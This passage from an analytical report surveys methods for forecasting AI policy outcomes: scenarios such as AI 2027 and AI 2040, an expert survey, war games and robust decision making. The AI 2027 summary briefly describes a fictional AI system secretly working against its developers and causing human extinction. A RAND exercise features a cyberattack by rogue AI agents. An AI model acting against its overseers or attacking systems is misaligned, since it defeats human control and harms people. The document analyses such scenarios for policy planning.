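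Whether China races also depends on American policy. Sullivan and Feldman expect that China would start racing almost overnight if the United States reached superintelligence, but they claim only that policymakers' decisions shape the future "at least on the margins". The effect could be much larger. Suppose China has a 30% chance of racing if Washington funds AI normally and a 70% chance if Washington launches an AI Manhattan Project. Officials who used the 30% figure to evaluate the project would miss one of its main drawbacks, which is that it could cause the race they designed it for.

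### AI 2027 and AI 2040

A scenario can also follow one history in detail up to a decision and then split. *AI 2027* does this, and was written after about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. It was drafted one period at a time until it reached an ending, then scrapped and started again.

AI 2027 splits into two endings in October 2027, after a leaked memo reveals that the best system of OpenBrain, a fictional American company, may be working against its developers. The evidence is inconclusive, and a Chinese rival is two months behind. A committee of company managers and government officials has to decide whether to keep using the system. In one ending they keep using it and humanity dies out. In the other they slow down and people keep control of AI, but a very small group ends up with most of the power.

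The difference between the race and slowdown endings does not measure the effect of the committee's decision, even though the endings appear to differ only in that decision. The writers based the race ending on what seemed most plausible to them. For the slowdown ending, they asked what would most likely lead to people staying in control. The most likely result of the committee slowing down could be much worse than that ending.

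*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) changes other assumptions. It puts two strong competitors only a month behind OpenBrain, which is closer to how the American industry has developed.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) mainly recommends a course of action, "Plan A", and compares it with four other plans. In Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, AI companies publish their research, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. The authors recommend adopting Plan A and predict what would happen if it were adopted. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the American government makes only good choices in the story, while everyone else behaves naturally and sometimes tries to thwart it.

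The group thinks that most AI policy proposals would look worse if their supporters had to write a detailed, plausible story in which the proposals succeed. It calls this test "scenario scrutiny". Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors, gave an example in an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise. If a deal to slow down collapsed after several years, the new race would start with perhaps 10 or 100 times as much computing power as the old one, and so be faster. Plan A therefore requires countries to destroy the data centres built under the deal if it breaks down. Someone writing a one-page proposal for a pause could easily have missed this problem.

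The authors also estimate the chance of the decision separately from the chance of a good result. They give Plan A, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo cites about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does. An official would also need to know the chance of catastrophe under the other plans, which Kokotajlo says are all more dangerous.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* records an objection that the Plan A scenario mixes realistic prediction with aspiration. The plan depends on a long series of good decisions, and governments rarely carry out a plan in full, so it would be useful to know what happens if the United States makes only some of those decisions.

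### A survey of 350 experts

The Council on Foreign Relations surveyed more than 350 foreign policy experts about 2035 for *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, published in July 2026. The experts rated, on a scale from 0 to 100, how coherent AI governance would be and how concentrated the ability to build frontier AI would be.

Respondents mostly agreed about governance. More than 80% gave it a score below 50, and the mean was 32. On concentration, 46% expected that only two or three actors would be able to build frontier models, and 54% expected that dozens of states and other actors would. Only 10% gave concentration a score between 40 and 60.

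If half the experts say 20 and half say 80, the mean of 50 describes a future that hardly anyone expects, so a planner should keep both futures as separate branches. CFR thinks the two groups disagree about technology. One expects better AI to keep needing more data and computing power, and the other expects breakthroughs that make it cheap. Part of the gap may also come from how experts interpret "frontier". In 2035, dozens of countries might be able to build today's best model, while only two or three can build the best model of that year.

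The experts also judged how particular events would change their answers.

| Event | Most common or notable answer |
|---|---|
| Serious AI accident | Over 60% expect more concentration, over 70% more coherent governance |
| Binding international treaty | 43% expect more concentration, over 70% more coherent governance |
| US-China conflict | 53% expect more concentration |
| Government takeover of a leading AI company | Over 60% expect more concentration |
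| Major release of an open model | Over 65% expect wider diffusion |
| Large protests against AI | 54% expect little effect on concentration, 44% more coherent governance |

CFR was surprised that so many people linked a treaty with concentration. It suggests that these people were thinking of nuclear arms control, which limits how many countries have nuclear weapons. A treaty could therefore make AI safer while strengthening the countries that already lead, which may give other countries a reason to oppose it.

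These answers are a step towards conditional forecasts, but most give only a direction. Someone who expects an accident to increase concentration might mean a rise of 2 points or 40. To use the answers in a forecast, CFR would have to ask for a second score, assuming the accident happens.

### Conditional forecasts and causes

Even a precise conditional forecast does not show what a decision would cause. Suppose relations between two powers are equally likely to be good or bad. They sign an AI treaty with a probability of 40% if relations are good and 10% if they are bad. The chance of a military crisis is 5% with good relations and 30% with bad ones, and the treaty has no effect on it. (These numbers are invented.)

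| Relations | Treaty | Chance of this combination | Chance of a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Yes | 0.20 | 5% |
| Bad | Yes | 0.05 | 30% |
| Good | No | 0.30 | 5% |
| Bad | No | 0.45 | 30% |

A treaty can be a sign of good relations between powers without improving those relations or lowering the risk of a crisis. For example, the chance of a crisis might be 5% when relations are good and 30% when they are bad. If relations have an 80% chance of being good when the powers sign a treaty, the chance of a crisis given a treaty is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%. If relations have only a 40% chance of being good when they don't sign, the chance of a crisis without a treaty is 20%. A forecaster who gave 10% and 20% would be perfectly calibrated, but a president who concluded from these forecasts that the treaty would halve the risk might make large concessions to get it without reducing the risk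 at all.

The error can also go the other way. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 because the Cuban missile crisis had frightened them. If governments sign agreements mainly when they feel in danger, crises may be more common after agreements than without them, even if every agreement helps.

One remedy is to ask for two forecasts, one assuming good relations and one assuming bad relations. In the example, the treaty would then make no difference to the risk of a crisis in either forecast. This works only if the forecaster has identified everything that affects both the treaty and the risk of a crisis, such as a change of leader or a recent accident.

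Forecasters can better isolate a treaty's effect by asking about a close vote. If all 100 US senators vote, a treaty needs 67 votes to pass. A forecaster could estimate the chance of a crisis if the treaty gets exactly 67 votes, and again if it gets 66. Relations with the other country would be almost the same in both cases, so most of the difference between the two forecasts should come from the treaty itself. But a vote this close is unlikely, so probably nobody will ever be able to score either forecast.

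### Role-playing a race

Surveys and scenarios usually show what one person or team expects rivals to do. In a role-playing exercise, different people make the decisions for each side, so they can surprise one another.

Intelligence Rising is a game about a race to AI that would change society as much as farming or steam power did. Two teams play governments and two play technology companies. In each turn, every team divides its research effort between technologies and picks up to two policy actions, which it can invent freely, without knowing what the others have chosen. A facilitator then decides what happens, using scores for each team's budget and its military, cyber and soft power.

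*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games played from September 2020 to July 2024 and lists 12 recurring patterns. Espionage was widespread. Companies stressed safety to governments but often gave it a low priority in their own work, and they usually sided with their home country. The losing bloc often used military force to stop the other from deploying its AI. Teams often reached the most advanced level at the same time. Players usually cooperated only when a government made them, and even then they often deceived one another. Good endings almost always required rivals to coordinate.

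These patterns are weak evidence about the real world. The three facilitators helped design the game, decided the results of players' actions, and wrote the paper. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. Some patterns may also come from the rules. For example, governments in the game tended to act slowly, but no team could take more than two policy actions in a turn.

The players' backgrounds matter too. The facilitators found that the Chinese government was generally more consistent than the American one in reducing risks, but 21 of the games took place in Britain, seven in the United States and none in China, so the finding may mainly reflect how Western participants imagine Chinese leaders. Even American players found it hard to switch between playing a Democratic and a Republican president.

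#### Exercises with officials

In RAND's exercises, all participants act as advisers to one government. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* reports hundreds of runs. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) summarises four in which participants faced a worldwide cyberattack by AI agents. They wanted completely different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI.

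Four runs cannot show how often real officials would choose a response. All four groups would have a 5% chance of choosing the same response even if only 47% of such groups preferred it. But the exercise did show that officials would first need to know who was behind the attack, so a government that expects this kind of attack should invest in finding that out quickly. In the exercise about a Chinese AGI programme, Predd and colleagues found a similar need to assess quickly whether being first to AGI would bring a lasting advantage.

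The choice of players can make an exercise more realistic. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France in which 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks. The officials know how their ministries work, but they risk nothing by making a bad decision in a game.

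Some evidence suggests that role-playing can predict real decisions. In 2002 the forecasting researcher Kesten Green published a test on six real conflicts, disguised so that participants would not recognise them. Role-players reached the same decision as the real parties 64% of the time. Game theorists predicted the decision correctly 37% of the time, and people using unaided judgement did so 28% of the time.

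This result is impressive because most of the role-players were students. It suggests that interaction between people reveals things that are hard to work out alone. But the participants chose from a short list of decisions, and most of the conflicts were about business or pay. In an AGI crisis, the options would be less clear, and a few unusual leaders would make the decisions. Games seem most useful for finding moves that analysts had not considered. If players repeatedly respond to an American chip embargo by threatening Taiwan, the forecast should include that response as a branch, but its frequency in the games is a poor estimate of its probability.

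### Choosing a robust policy

Robust decision making starts with a policy and looks for the conditions in which it fails. Robert Lempert and other RAND researchers developed it for problems on which experts cannot agree about probabilities. Analysts list the available policies, uncertainties and goals, then use a computer model to test each policy in hundreds or thousands of futures. They use what they learn from the failures to improve the policy, and then test it again. The US government used this method in a 2012 study of the Colorado River, where nobody knew how much rain would fall or how fast cities would grow.

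Analysts can compare policies by regret, the difference between a policy's result in a given future and the best result any available policy could have achieved in that future. Suppose a government could launch a crash programme to build AGI, negotiate international limits, or hedge. Hedging means funding research at a normal pace, protecting power grids and hospitals from AI-enabled attacks, and developing ways to verify a treaty. The table gives an invented score for each policy, where higher is better, with its regret in brackets.

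| Policy | A lead is decisive | Rivals copy easily | AI spreads slowly | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash programme | 100 (0) | 30 (50) | 50 (20) | 50 |
| International limits | 20 (80) | 80 (0) | 60 (10) | 80 |
| Hedge | 60 (40) | 60 (20) | 70 (0) | 40 |

Hedging is the best policy only if AI spreads slowly, but it has the smallest maximum regret. The government can then work out which beliefs would favour another policy. If the other two futures are equally likely, the crash programme does better on average than hedging only if the chance of a decisive lead is above 38%, and international limits do better only if it is below about 11%. Officials who disagree about whether that chance is 15% or 35% can therefore agree to hedge.

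The scores also depend on decisions by other governments, which the table does not show. International limits score 80 in the second column only if China agrees to them. If China is 50% likely to refuse, and the score after a refusal is 30, the average is 55, which is worse than hedging. An analyst should therefore include a rival's likely responses in the scores before comparing policies.

The regret rule's recommendation can change when someone adds a policy that the rule itself would reject. Suppose the fourth policy is sabotaging the rival's AI programme, which scores 115 if a lead is decisive and 0 otherwise. Its largest regret is 80, so nobody following the rule would choose it. But it raises the best score in the decisive case to 115, which increases the largest regret from hedging to 55. The largest regret from the crash programme stays at 50, so the rule now favours the crash programme,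 although neither policy has changed. Analysts should check whether their recommendation depends on an option that nobody would use.

#### Warning signs

A government that hedges can decide in advance what would make it change course. Suppose it gives a decisive lead a 25% chance and treats the other two futures as equally likely. As a warning sign, it chooses the leading company pulling steadily further ahead of its rivals for a year. This has an 80% chance of happening if a lead is going to be decisive and a 20% chance otherwise. If it happens, the chance of a decisive lead rises to

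0.25 × 0.8 / (0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2) = 57%

This is above the 38% threshold, so the government should move towards the crash programme. But there is still a 43% chance that the alarm is false, so it should begin with steps that it can easily undo, such as reserving computing power. The sign must also come early enough to act on, and waiting a year for it would be useless if AI progress were so fast that a few months' lead was decisive. Rivals may also react to the trigger. China would have a reason to speed up if it knew that falling behind would set off an American crash programme.

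The table should include extreme futures even if they seem unlikely. In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) point out that American officials foresaw many of the forces behind the September 11 attacks and Russia's invasion of Ukraine but mostly failed to plan for the most severe forms those forces could take. *The future of AI*, from the European think tank CFG, provides five scenarios for testing policies, ranging from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion.

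The most serious limitation of applying these methods to AI is the lack of a good model. Engineers can calculate how much water a new reservoir would hold in a dry decade, but analysts have no comparable way to calculate how a treaty would affect the risk of war in a world with AGI. Thousands of computer runs would only repeat the analyst's guesses, so a small table whose numbers everyone can see and dispute is probably more useful.

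### Whether these methods improve decisions

The clearest evidence comes from a 2017 experiment in which Min Gong, Robert Lempert and colleagues asked people to recommend a strategy for managing fisheries, using a computer tool that presented the uncertainty either as scenarios or as a forecast. People who saw scenarios were more likely to choose strategies that worked across the whole range of futures, apparently because they paid more attention to the worst ones. The experiment shows that scenarios can change choices in the way their designers intend, but not that the choices would have turned out better, since a robust strategy gives up some benefit in the most likely future.

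There is less evidence from real organisations. Gruetzemacher and colleagues cite the best-known success, in which the oil company Shell used scenarios in the early 1970s and handled the 1973 oil crisis better than its competitors. But people remember Shell because it succeeded, and companies whose scenarios were useless had little reason to publicise them. There seems to be no comparable study of whether AI scenarios or exercises have improved a government's decisions.

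Scenarios can also mislead, because a vivid story seems more likely than it is. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in the coming year. They asked another group to estimate the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two superpowers would then suspend relations. The second group gave a probability more than three times as high, although its event was a special case of the first group's.

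Considering many scenarios does not necessarily solve this. Philip Tetlock had experts imagine several futures for Canada and Japan in detail, and the probabilities they then assigned added up to well over 100%. The experts who drew on several theories, usually the better forecasters, were the most affected because they could find something plausible in every scenario.

*AI 2027* may have had a similar effect. Rodriguez and Cox report that millions of people have read it, including Vice President JD Vance. In November 2025 its writers added a note clarifying that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI, but that their median dates were somewhat later. A reader who remembers only the story could easily mistake the most likely year for a confident prediction.

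But people can also give strange events too little weight. Pavel and colleagues quote the economist Thomas Schelling, who warned in 1962 of a tendency "to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". If the right figure for a dangerous event is 10%, a vivid story may make officials' estimates more accurate if they start at 1%, but will make them less accurate if they start at 30%. Organisers can find out which is happening by asking participants for probabilities before and after an exercise and checking that the probabilities of all possible outcomes add up to 100%.

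A good exercise is of little use if leaders ignore it. In September 1964 senior American officials, including the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, took part in a Pentagon war game called Sigma II. In the game, bombing North Vietnam failed to make it give up, and the United States was drawn into a large ground war. The United States began its real bombing campaign six months later.
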